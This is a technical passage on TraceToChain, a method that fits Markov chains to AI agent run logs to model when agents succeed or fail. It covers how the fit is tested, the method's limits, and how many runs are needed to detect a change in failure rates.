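*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers a program called TraceToChain, released in April 2026, that fits a Markov chain to records of agent runs and tests the fit:

1. Describe each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. Group similar steps into states.
2. Count the jumps between states, and from each state to success or failure, and turn the counts into probabilities. Add one to every count so that a jump missing from a small sample does not get a probability of zero.
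3. Compare this first-order chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with a second-order chain, in which it also depends on the state before. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.
4. Compare the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the fitted chain predicts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two distribution functions.
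5. Accept the chain only if it passes both tests.

In trials on artificial logs, the program accepted all 30 sets of runs from a first-order chain. It rejected all 15 sets from a second-order chain, but only because of the comparison in step 3. The test of completion times rejected none of them, so a good match between predicted and observed times is weak evidence that the first-order chain is right.

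For seven more sets of artificial runs, the program fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted what share of the others would succeed by a given step. Its predictions were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. These runs also came from a Markov chain, so the result shows that the program can recover such a chain but doesn't test whether real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on raw runs from real benchmarks to future work and suggests semi-Markov and hidden Markov models as the next options when the simple chain fails.

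A fault-tree analyst would need to adapt the method, because the test in step 4 uses only successful runs, while modelling a basic event requires the time of failure. None of the artificial logs had a failure rate that drifted with step number or context length, so whether the program can detect such drift is unknown. The order comparison also favours the simpler chain when data are scarce. With five states, the second-order chain has 150 free parameters by the usual count and the first-order chain has 30, so the second-order chain must improve the log-likelihood by more than 120 to be selected.

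The choice of states also affects whether the process is first-order. If each error makes later errors more likely, the state must include the number of errors so far. Labels such as "planning" and "calling a tool" omit this count, and to add it, someone has to check the steps against correct answers.

A more direct test is to compare hazard rates early and late in the run. For each period, the analyst divides the number of first failures by the number of steps that agents took before failing. The analyst should compare rates within tasks, since pooling easy and hard tasks makes the hazard rate appear to fall. If the failure rate is 0.01 per step for the first 50 steps and 0.02 for the next 50, detecting the change with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 85 runs. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about 500 runs, so the assumption of a constant hazard rate is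 hardest to test for the most reliable agents.
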